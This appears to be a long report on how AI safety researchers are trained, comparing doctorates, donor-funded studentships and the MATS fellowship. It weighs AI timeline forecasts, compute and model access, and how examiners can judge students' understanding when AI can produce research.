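A smaller scheme, the Cooperative AI PhD fellowship, funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. According to the grants directory Granted, students can apply from any region and study in any department of an accredited university. They can apply before they have a place, but they get the money only if they enrol.

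#### Oxford's governance studentships

Technical AI governance is the search for technical tools to help people govern AI, such as a way for an outside auditor to examine a model without seeing private data. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy gave the University of Oxford £4,251,555 over four years to create a programme in the subject. The money is for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* (2025). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Technical AI Governance Programme* lists eight affiliated DPhil students by name.

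The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Studentship Structure* describes two routes to a studentship. Students can propose a project directly to the computer science or engineering department, or enter one of them through a doctoral training centre and spend the first year on technical courses. Either way, the department admits the student, much as it did under the Future of Humanity Institute's earlier DPhil scholarships. Applicants also have to email the programme manager, or the panel that awards the studentships may never see their application (the Initiative's *How to Apply?*).

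*Vacancies*, from Oxford's TSG Lab, calls the scheme "one of the few routes" to full funding for this subject there and recommends it especially to overseas students worried about fees. The second supervisor is also useful, since a computer scientist may know little about regulation.

AIMS CDT's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship* advertises a place starting in October 2026, which would run until autumn 2030. A four-year grant awarded in March 2025 would normally end about a year and a half before that. Oxford may have set money aside or found another source to cover the gap, but an applicant should ask about this.

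#### Courses and research projects

Philosopher Adam Elga and a colleague used an Open Philanthropy course development grant for an undergraduate seminar at Princeton in autumn 2023. *New Princeton course on longtermism* (2023) lists eleven weeks of reading, mostly on ethics and decision theory, with one week on AI. That week, students read Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI systems could threaten human survival, and a reply questioning whether preventing extinction from AI is an urgent priority. A grant like this can interest students in the subject, but those who want to write a doctorate on it still have to find a supervisor.

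Governments have more recently begun to fund alignment research on a larger scale. Griffin (2026) reports that the British government's AI safety institute awarded £27 million to the first 60 projects in its Alignment Project, an average of £450,000 each. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the winning projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

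Project money often goes to people who already have a doctorate. For example, King's College London (2025) advertised a two-year post, funded by an Open Philanthropy grant, on detecting deception and other bad intentions from a language model's internal activity. Two years suits a postdoctoral researcher but is too short for a doctoral student. The researcher may help train students during the post, but then has to find another job.

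Project grants may still be the quickest way to get more supervisors. If one graduate in ten becomes a supervisor, the model's ten supervisors take about a year and a half to produce one more, after the initial five-year wait. A grant that persuades an established professor to start working on AI safety could add one within months. Russell did something similar at Berkeley when he recruited seven other professors. The number of applications to the Alignment Project suggests that many academics would be willing, though some will have relabelled existing work. A funder could discourage this by requiring each professor to take on at least one doctoral student in AI safety, and by paying for that student until the thesis is finished.

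Companies also spend some money on training. Granted estimates that Anthropic spends more than $75,000 on each of its four-month fellows, most of it on computing power. A Buterin fellow receives a stipend of $80,000 over two years.

### Depending on a few donors

Open Philanthropy paid for its own fellows, half the cost of five Buterin fellows, the Princeton seminar, Oxford's governance studentships and the research post at King's. It also paid for much of the Future of Humanity Institute and Russell's centre at Berkeley, and for the evaluation course that ended in Valencia. A change of mind at this one organisation could affect students at most of the universities that train AI safety researchers. The pause in the Buterin fellowships is a small example, since it removed an option for anyone who had planned to apply for one alongside a doctorate starting in autumn 2027.

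Donors also influence what students study. To qualify for a Buterin fellowship, research must aim to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Interpretability counts if it helps people judge whether an AI system's future behaviour could cause such a catastrophe. Preventing collisions between driverless cars does not count on its own, although the institute considers it valuable. A student who wants to keep the money has a reason to describe an uncertain project as a way to reduce the risk of extinction, and perhaps to avoid pursuing results that point to other topics.

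The Future of Life Institute also tries to influence fellows' careers. It thinks that joining a company that is racing to build very capable AI without pushing for strong regulation does more harm than good, even if the job is in safety. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies, and fellows must agree to give half their pay to charity if they join one within two years of the fellowship. Six of the 14 Berkeley graduates mentioned earlier now work at one of these companies. A similar pledge would have required any of them who joined within two years of graduating to give away half their pay.

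The institute wants researchers to have no financial conflicts of interest, and a student who expects a job at OpenAI may well hesitate to criticise it. But frontier AI companies employ many of the people who work on making their models safe. A donor who keeps graduates away from these jobs is making a strategic choice that reasonable people in the field would dispute, and is asking students to accept it before they have started their research.

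The best defence of the donors is that they gave students some freedom from academic fashion. Many academics dismissed alignment when Open Philanthropy started paying for it. A student who depended on a supervisor's robotics grant would probably have had to work on robotics, whereas a student with a fellowship could propose something the department thought odd. Fellows still needed a willing supervisor and had to satisfy examiners. But ordinary research funders also have favourite subjects, and a donor who likes an unpopular one adds variety. As for company funding, some of the observers in Tiku's article worry that it can distort how researchers approach their work.

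In 2015 this defence was very strong, because the subject would have had hardly any money without the donors. It is weaker in 2026, because alignment is less unpopular, governments are starting to fund it, and a large donor can itself make a topic fashionable. The broad mandate of the Open Philanthropy fellowships still seems a better model than detailed conditions on topics and jobs. Students who choose their own questions will waste some of the money, but they may also find something the donor has missed.

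A department can fairly cheaply reduce the damage if a donor changes plans. Before admitting a student, it should have the money for the whole doctorate, including a reserve for an extra year, and it should avoid letting one donor pay for most of a year's intake. Students also need to know at the start what will happen to their funding if they change topic.

### Fewer computing students

Computing enrolment at American universities is falling while AI safety researchers are trying to recruit students. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) found that graduate enrolment in computer and information science was 10.4% lower in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, and undergraduate enrolment at four-year colleges was 12.4% lower. These figures are preliminary, and the center will publish final ones in January.

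Most of the missing graduate students probably wanted master's degrees. Across all subjects, master's enrolment fell by 3.7% and doctoral enrolment by only 0.5%. The clearinghouse's highlights do not give separate figures for the two in computing, but an official survey of science, engineering and health students found a similar pattern a year earlier. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports that total enrolment in these subjects fell by about 22,000 between 2024 and 2025. Master's enrolment fell by roughly 25,000, or 5%, so doctoral enrolment must have stayed about the same or risen slightly.

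The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links the enrollment trends to cost, new limits on federal loans for graduate students, and uncertainty about technology jobs because of AI. Cost and loan limits should matter less for doctorates, since universities usually pay doctoral students in computer science. Uncertainty about jobs might even help AI safety, because students who doubt that companies will need ordinary programmers in five years may prefer to study how to control the systems replacing them, though nobody has yet shown that students are making this choice.

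A good doctoral programme in AI safety is unlikely to run out of applicants soon. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish research fellowships in the field in 2026, and many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If one in twenty of those finishing wanted a doctorate, there would be at least 100 applicants. Nineteen supervisors with four students each would have about 15 places a year. The fall in undergraduate numbers could be more serious in the early 2030s, when those students would start doctorates.

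Master's programmes have more immediate reasons to worry because they depend on fees. In another invented example, a department has 100 master's students who each pay $30,000 a year. If enrolment fell by 10.4%, the department would lose $312,000 a year, which could easily pay one or two professors. Some departments may respond by adding an AI safety option to attract students. Others will stop hiring, leaving fewer jobs for new graduates who want to supervise AI safety students. If only one graduate in twenty became a supervisor, the ten supervisors in the model would gain one colleague every three years, about as many as they would lose to companies at the 3.4% rate.

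## A doctorate or a short fellowship

Because universities have so few supervisors, many people who want to do AI safety research take a short training fellowship instead of starting a doctorate. The main example is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit programme based mostly in Berkeley and London. By January 2026 it had supported more than 500 researchers, according to its guide for applicants.

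### From application to extension

MATS took applications until 6 September 2026 for the cohort that starts on 19 January 2027. Applicants chose one or more of seven tracks, which range from experiments and theory to policy and biosecurity. They wrote two long answers, named two referees and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced on the experimental track took tests of research taste and programming, and the programming test took three to five hours. Applicants then chose "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. Mentors interviewed applicants or set them tasks, then ranked the people they wanted. Applicants ranked the streams, and MATS used both rankings to make each successful applicant one offer by mid-November.

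MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares applying to the fellowship with applying to PhD supervisors. The fellowship starts sooner, about four and a half months after the application deadline, compared with about nine for an American doctorate.

Most applicants to MATS do not get in. The table gives the summer 2026 figures from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's data.

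| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did the early screening and scoring. On the experimental track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%.

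These scores only weakly predict how people do once they arrive. A review of several cohorts by MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A timed programming test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. This may be partly because mentors rated only people who had got in, most of whom had presumably done well on the test. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a department can pick good experimenters with a timed test.

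MATS fellows work 40 hours a week on a research project for 12 weeks. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager, who helps when a project stalls. They normally submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. MATS pays $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total, and covers housing, travel and weekday meals. Fellows on technical tracks can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, according to MATS's call for applications.

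About three-quarters of fellows then stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Those who take the longest extension spend about 15 months on research in total. An extension requires a mentor's endorsement and a good result in a double-blind review of the fellow's work so far. In its autumn 2026 call, MATS offered $7,680 a month for the extension, or about $92,000 a year, compared with $40,000 a year for a Buterin fellow doing a doctorate in the United States.

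MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors for a ten-week programme. A year later, the summer cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and in autumn 2026 MATS began running three cohorts a year. If all three were as large as the summer 2026 cohort, MATS would train about 360 people a year.

Other programmes suit people at different stages. ARENA, a four- to five-week course in London, teaches the programming skills that alignment experiments require, so it comes before a research fellowship rather than replacing one. Anthropic's four-month fellowship pairs each fellow with a mentor from the company.

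### Explaining why the research matters

MATS alumni who reviewed the work of the program's summer 2023 cohort thought the fellows were much better at writing concrete research plans than at explaining their "theory of change", meaning how the research would help make AI safer. For example, a fellow might plan in detail how to detect deception from a model's internal activity without explaining who would use the detector and what they would do when it found deception.

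In response, MATS ran weekly discussion groups for its next winter cohort. Over seven weeks, fellows discussed questions such as how hard alignment is, whether methods that work on current models will work on AGI, and which government measures could reduce the risk. The organisers thought most of the improvement would come from repeated practice, ideally with feedback from a mentor or other researchers, and did not expect the reading list to solve the problem.

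A doctorate leaves more time for that practice, but a student can easily finish one without it. Computer science examiners want an original contribution to the field, and conference reviewers rarely ask whether a paper makes a catastrophe less likely. A supervisor or a MATS mentor could fix much of this by asking for a page on that question with every project proposal.

### The argument against a doctorate

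The argument against starting a doctorate in 2027 has three premises. First, AI that does research better than people may arrive before the student finishes. Second, the most useful safety research needs frontier models, and universities have neither the computing power to train them nor permission to look inside them. Third, the student doesn't need the degree, because employers hire people without it.

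If all three are true, five years at a university is a poor plan. If only one is false, the conclusion is weaker but may still hold. A student who could do excellent research at a university might still leave if all of that research would come too late to matter.

### Whether AI will get there first

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, moved its forecast dates sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term refers roughly to the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A student who started a doctorate in September 2027 would still be in the first term at the end of that year.

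Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. They then projected forward in several ways:

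| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent improvement in models' research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in how much staff report that AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods rely on recent data from one company, so they are not independent. The METR estimate is also rough. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3, in which case AI's part would be only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

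The group's forecasts have moved a lot. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the dates hardly changed in August. Kokotajlo, the author who expected the fastest progress, still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. An applicant who planned around each update would have changed course more than once in a year.

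Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

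The two groups were forecasting different things. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI system could replace researchers at Anthropic years before it met that standard for lawyers and accountants. Even so, a typical panellist would probably find the November forecast far too early.

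The panel may have underestimated the pace of progress. Its median expert predicted that, by the end of 2026, the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

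Surveys of experts also have older problems. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how answers change substantially with the wording of a question, and how surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about the field. Among AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the median forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047.

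An applicant should probably take seriously the chance that AI will do most AI research before 2032, when a five-year doctorate from 2027 would end. That is a reason to avoid a thesis that produces nothing useful until its final year, but a weaker reason to avoid doctorates altogether, because students publish before they finish. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed first authors about 312 papers on large general-purpose AI models and found that the median project took 123 days. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his supervisors published *The Off-Switch Game* about four years before he finished his doctorate at Berkeley.

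Human researchers could also still be useful after such a system arrives. Somebody will need to check what the AI researchers produce, and a company might want people for that even if it no longer needed them for anything else. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened, the system would arrive later, leaving more time for safety research of every kind.

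### Four GPUs for a few days

AI researchers train and run models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers, most of them doctoral students, at 35 institutions about the computing available to them. Typical respondents could use four GPUs for days at a time. Most (85%) had no budget for renting computers online, and 66% rated their institution's computing three out of five or lower. One respondent said the wait for GPUs could reach two or three days, and another said it was a lot longer near conference deadlines.

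The survey was small and recruited partly through social media, but the accompanying experiments show the limits more clearly. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long academic equipment would need for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to pre-train on 64 GPUs. On four A100s, a type of GPU common in universities, it would take 41 days with ordinary settings and 18 with the best combination of efficiency methods. A version with 6.9 billion parameters, still far smaller than a frontier model, would need 170 days on the same four GPUs.

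The gap in computing power between industry and universities is growing. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* that the computing power used to train notable AI models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold during a five-year doctorate. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, and Epoch AI found none that came from a university.

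Governments offer some help with computing. A pilot of America's National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million in September 2026 to set up a permanent operations centre. But the award that funds ACCESS, an older programme that shares supercomputers among universities, ends in 2027. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), such public schemes will widen access to computing but are unlikely to close much of the gap in AI research.

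A student can't train a frontier model at a university, but much published research doesn't require it. Accepted papers in Hao and colleagues' study used a median of four GPUs, and about three-quarters of the papers they collected had a senior author at an academic institution. Only studies of pre-training used significantly more GPUs than the rest. The GPU counts are probably somewhat low, since 46% of the authors who could be checked had used more GPUs than they reported in their papers.

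Papers produced with more powerful computers also get surprisingly few extra citations. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 with usable figures, the 20% with the most powerful equipment had at least 84% of the reported computing capability in any year, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Having ten times as much capability was associated with a citation ranking about 3.5 percentage points higher.

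This is good news for students, but it doesn't settle the question for AI safety. Citations don't measure whether a paper made anything safer, and a study of published papers leaves out the experiments that nobody at a university could attempt. Testing whether a monitoring method still works on the most capable model might be worth more than twenty well-cited papers about small ones.

### Access to models

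Some of this gap closes when companies release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then download the model, change it and examine what happens inside. Researchers in Hao and colleagues' study most often used Llama, a family of such models from Meta. By October 2026 open-weight models had come close to the most capable models. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a score of 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on an index where only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. Moonshot promised to release the model's weights by 4 November.

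Downloading a model is easier than running it. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte desktop GPU, which cost about $1,300 in 2024. An earlier Kimi model had about a trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 500 gigabytes, more than the 320 gigabytes on four A100s. A student could study the small model at home but would need a shared cluster for the large one.

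Interpretability is a good subject for a student with little computing power, because many of its methods require running a model rather than training one. Activation patching, for example, compares a few runs of an existing model. The student may have to leave it to others to test whether a mechanism found this way also appears in a much larger model.

Universities are at a disadvantage in studying closed models. An outsider can send questions to a commercial model and read the answers but usually can't inspect its weights, training data or unreleased versions. A student can't learn from the finished model alone how an unwanted behavior developed during a frontier model's training. For this kind of question, the second premise of the argument against a doctorate is correct.

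A fellowship gives only limited help with access to models and computing. MATS has mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who can steer fellows towards questions that matter inside those companies, but the programme's web pages include no promise of access to unreleased models. Its computing budget of $16,000 a month would rent about a dozen A100s at the 2024 price of a long reservation, which was about $650,000 for eight over five years. This is more than most doctoral students have, but far too little to train a frontier model.

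A fellow with twelve weeks also has to choose a question that will produce something in that time. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of research that needed more patience. CLIP, a 2021 model that connects images with text, made big improvements that people credited mainly to its training objective. About three years later, more careful experiments showed that they had given the objective too much credit. Khandelwal and colleagues think academic laboratories are the ideal place for such checks. AI safety has plenty of similar questions, such as which part of a model's safety training changes its behaviour, and a company about to release the model has little reason to spend a year on them.

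University researchers can also publish results that embarrass a company, if they don't depend on it for money or access. But Allen and Taufer worry that academics choose research that is easy to fund over research they consider more important, and the NSF's success rate for grant applications fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year. A student funded by a grant for somebody else's project may have less freedom than a MATS fellow.

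Money for computers may not be what holds most researchers back. In an older survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, AI researchers named talent more often than computing power as what limited their choice of projects. The survey predates the most recent growth in training costs, so it is limited evidence about conditions in 2026.

### What employers ask for

Companies and nonprofits hire researchers without doctorates. Anthropic's advertisements for research posts in 2025 typically asked for a bachelor's degree in a related subject or equivalent experience. Nina Panickssery took part in MATS in summer 2023 and wrote a paper there on steering a language model by changing its internal activity. The paper won an award at a leading conference, and she became a research scientist at Anthropic, according to MATS. Cody Rushing, another former MATS fellow, went to Redwood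 Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control.

Two success stories from MATS's own website aren't strong evidence. The site also reports that 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI safety, but some of them presumably already had a doctorate.

A fellowship probably helps applicants most by getting them a reference that employers trust because they know the AI safety researcher who wrote it. MATS seems to select in a similar way, since references from people at AI safety organisations were the most useful for applicants in summer 2026. A doctoral student whose supervisor is unknown in the field could spend five years without getting such a reference.

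A doctorate matters more for university jobs. Oxford wanted one for its senior researcher in 2026, and anyone hoping to become a professor and supervise doctoral students will almost always need one. If everyone interested in AI safety skipped the degree, the shortage of supervisors would continue. Individual applicants have no duty to solve this, but donors deciding between fellowships and doctorates should consider it.

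Employers who don't ask for a doctorate may still want the skills a good one teaches, especially the ability to work with little supervision. Doctoral students practise this for years. A MATS fellow gets perhaps three months with close support and up to a year with more independence, which is enough for some people but not others. The third premise is therefore mostly true of formal requirements outside universities, but a fellowship doesn't necessarily replace the experience of a doctorate.

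### One applicant in 2027

Suppose an applicant finishes a computer science degree in May 2027. She can program and has trained small models but has never published a paper. She has an offer from MATS for the summer cohort, which runs from 1 June to 20 August, and another for a five-year American doctorate that starts in September. Her doctoral supervisor would be an interpretability researcher who knows AI safety well.

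She could spend the summer at MATS and start the doctorate in September, so she has to choose between them only if she wants a MATS extension. That leaves three routes: MATS with a year's extension and then a job, the doctorate alone, or MATS for the summer followed by the doctorate.

The table shows how many months of safety research she would do on each route before AI could replace top researchers. It assumes that courses take up half of her first doctoral year, that she spends three months looking for a job after the extension or the doctorate, and that she stays in AI safety throughout.

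| AI can replace top researchers at the end of | MATS, extension, job | Doctorate alone | MATS, then doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 2031 | 52 | 46 | 49 |
| 2045 | 220 | 211 | 214 |

If AI arrives at the end of 2027, the doctorate alone is clearly the worst choice, because two months is barely enough time to settle into the department. Seven months isn't much either, perhaps enough for one finished project and part of another, but the extension would at least keep her near experienced people during what could be a very important year, and she might help them check the work of AI researchers. An applicant who was confident of this date and already had useful skills should skip both and look for a job immediately.

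The choice is harder if AI arrives in 2031. The fellowship route gives her six more months of research than the doctorate, about 13% more. She would also have spent about three years in a job, possibly with access to frontier models. As a doctoral student, she would have had four years with a good supervisor and probably several papers, but AI would have arrived before she got the degree. The doctorate makes sense in this case only if the training makes her research more than 13% better on average. It easily could if her supervisor knows AI safety well, but it almost certainly won't if the supervisor wants her to spend two years on an unrelated grant.

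If AI takes until 2045, the gap shrinks to about 4%. Choosing good questions and training other people during those 18 years matters far more. The doctorate also lets her apply for academic jobs, so she should probably take it unless she is sure she wants to work at a company.

Counting months gives her first month of research the same weight as her fiftieth, and it doesn't account for the possibility that safety work is worth more when fewer people have done it. Still, the count shows that the two routes differ dramatically only if AI arrives very soon. To choose between them, she needs a view on how likely AI is to arrive in the next year or two rather than later, but not an exact forecast.

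She can also change her mind. Doctoral students can leave for a job, and many American departments award a master's degree to those who leave after a couple of years. A MATS fellow can apply for a doctorate during the extension and would probably have a better application by then, though she would start a year later and might not get the same supervisor. For someone who is unsure, going to MATS in the summer and then starting the doctorate seems best. She would lose little under any of the three dates, except for some research in late 2027, and by September she will know whether she likes the work. She should ask the department before June whether she could postpone the doctorate by a year, in case she wants the MATS extension.

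A person who has already published two good papers has less to gain from more supervision and could apply for jobs. An applicant without a supervisor who understands AI safety is usually better off with the fellowship. In Britain, where a doctorate can take three or four years and often has fewer courses, the difference between a doctorate and a fellowship would be smaller.

### Combining the two

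A doctoral student can also do a fellowship partway through. The MATS summer cohort fits into the long American vacation, but the autumn cohort clashes with teaching. A fellowship would be most useful after the first or second year, when the student knows enough to use a mentor's time well but can still change the subject of the thesis. An hour a week with a specialist could also make up for a supervisor who works in a different field.

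During term, MATS occasionally lets exceptionally strong candidates with other serious commitments work 20 hours a week instead of 40, for half the pay. Remote work is also possible if the mentor agrees. People who need a J-1 exchange visa can't participate part-time in the United States, but they can do so remotely or from Britain. Students who already have a stipend should check whether its terms allow a second one.

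Another option is an internship at an AI company. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report, describes how internships and joint projects give some academic researchers access to company clusters with hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. This can provide enough computing power for one chapter of a thesis. But companies don't always let researchers publish or share the results, and a student can't use experiments in a thesis if the examiners aren't allowed to see them. Before the internship starts, the student and supervisor should get the company's written agreement on what can go into the thesis. They should also keep a second project going at the university that doesn't depend on the company.

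## Judging the students and the programme

Whichever route a student takes, someone has to decide whether the student has learned to do research. Donors need to know whether the programme added researchers the field would not otherwise have had, because a programme that admits people who are already good may have excellent graduates who would have done nearly as well without it.

### What a thesis used to prove

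Universities have traditionally judged students by a thesis, published papers and an oral examination. The thesis shows that the student can keep working on one problem for years. Papers show that reviewers outside the department found the results new and apparently correct. In the oral examination, people who have read the thesis can ask why the student chose one method over another. Examiners could put a good deal of trust in the written work because few people could write a correct proof or get a complicated experiment to work without understanding it.

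AI has broken this connection. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Software had checked that proof and some of the others, but the next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the results yet. A thesis chapter could likewise be correct before anybody understands it.

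In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, siddevic recalls an audience member at a talk asking what a paper is worth if a model can produce it from a simple prompt. The result may be as valuable to the field as before, but the paper is very weak evidence about the student whose name is on it.

Conferences are also receiving many more papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and it has listed 1,665. ICLR, a machine learning conference where AI safety researchers often publish, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year. Reviewers can hardly give each paper the attention they used to, so examiners can probably learn less from an acceptance as well.

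Some of this trouble is older than AI. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) recalls the saying that "deans can't read but they can count", and thinks computer scientists were already splitting their work into the smallest pieces a conference would accept. Theory papers list authors alphabetically, so a reader can't tell who did what. Recommendation letters used to help readers who knew how much to discount the praise, but many now seem to be AI-written too.

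### Caps, disclosures and videos

Several rules introduced in 2026 limit the number of papers without testing anyone's understanding. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September, compared with 20,569 two years earlier. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced a new limit on 1 October as a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. According to Avasthi (2026), each submitter may send up to two papers per calendar month, including any that are rejected, and have up to three under consideration at once.

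Avasthi objects that the limit ties the pace of published science to the free time of volunteer moderators. This is a fair complaint from someone whose experiments run faster with AI. The limit is also easy to avoid because it applies only to the person who submits, and telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Even a student working alone could post 24 papers a year, far more than an examiner is likely to read.

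ICLR allows 20 papers per author, but only one from "new authors" who have never published at a major AI conference. Most first-year doctoral students are new authors, so a department that expects several conference papers by the end of the second year should check whether the conferences still allow that many.

STOC requires authors to disclose any substantial use of AI. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, doesn't see what reviewers should do with this information, since authors are already responsible for mistakes and, as he understands it, what they disclose won't affect acceptance. If so, authors have no reason to lie, but students would if thesis examiners gave lower marks for heavy AI use. Fortnow expects the same problem if hiring committees start judging people by their disclosures.

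STOC's requirement that authors explain their work on video is the more useful rule for examiners. The organisers were worried about talks by people who could not answer basic questions about their own papers, because AI tools now let authors solve important problems without understanding them (STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*). STOC also now limits each author to five submissions, removes anonymity, and posts every submission publicly. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

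Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video lasts 20 to 30 minutes, and an author has to appear in it and explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof, and what was difficult about it. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper purely because the talk is poor.

A recording is still a fairly weak test. An author could rehearse an AI-written explanation until it sounded natural, and nobody can interrupt to ask what happens without the third assumption. Only one author has to take part, so a student could leave the explaining to a colleague. A live examination of one student avoids both problems, which gives universities an advantage over conferences.

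A group of theory professors has proposed something closer to such an examination for academic hiring. Candidates would choose at most three of their works from July 2026 onwards for the committee to consider, along with any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand those works, for example in a "chalk talk" at a blackboard.

The limit of three has precedents. The German and Dutch research funders judge applicants on a few chosen publications, and Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, reports that every hiring committee she has sat on asked for three. The limit removes the incentive to write many papers, but it doesn't show who did the thinking, so the professors' second recommendation matters more for examining students.

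### What an examiner could ask

Schaffner and Torgler argue in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* that excellent researchers will increasingly be those who choose good questions, recognise failure and make decisions that others can audit. An examiner can ask about all three if the student has kept a dated log of experiments and decisions.

Take the project described earlier, in which a student trains a model further on medical texts and tests whether it still relies on the same internal pattern to refuse dangerous requests. The examiner could spend two hours on five requests:

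| The examiner's request | A good answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open the log at an experiment that failed and explain it. | The student remembers what they expected, why they gave up and what they changed. | The log has no failures, or only software errors. |
| Sketch the graph you would have seen if your main claim were false. | Refusals fall just as much when the student suppresses a random pattern. | The student redraws the graph in the thesis. |
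| Suppose the effect disappeared in three of ten repeated runs. What would you do? | The student suggests a cause, and a test that could rule it out. | The student reports the average of the ten. |
| Spend $500 on one more experiment. | The student chooses one that could overturn a conclusion. | The student repeats the work on a bigger model without saying why. |
| Who should act differently because of this thesis? | A developer whose safety monitor tracks the old pattern should test it again. | The thesis "contributes to AI safety". |

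The third and fourth requests are hard to prepare for because the examiner can invent the result and change the budget on the day. Students don't have to get everything right. A student who says "I don't know, but I'd look at the runs with the highest learning rate first" has probably done the work.

All five requests test the student without AI, but the student will work with it afterwards. The examination could therefore include an afternoon in which the student works on a small, unfamiliar dataset with an AI agent. The examiner would look at what the student asked the agent to do, which results they checked and which they rejected. Fortnow worries about rewarding people for access to expensive models, so every student should get the same model and budget.

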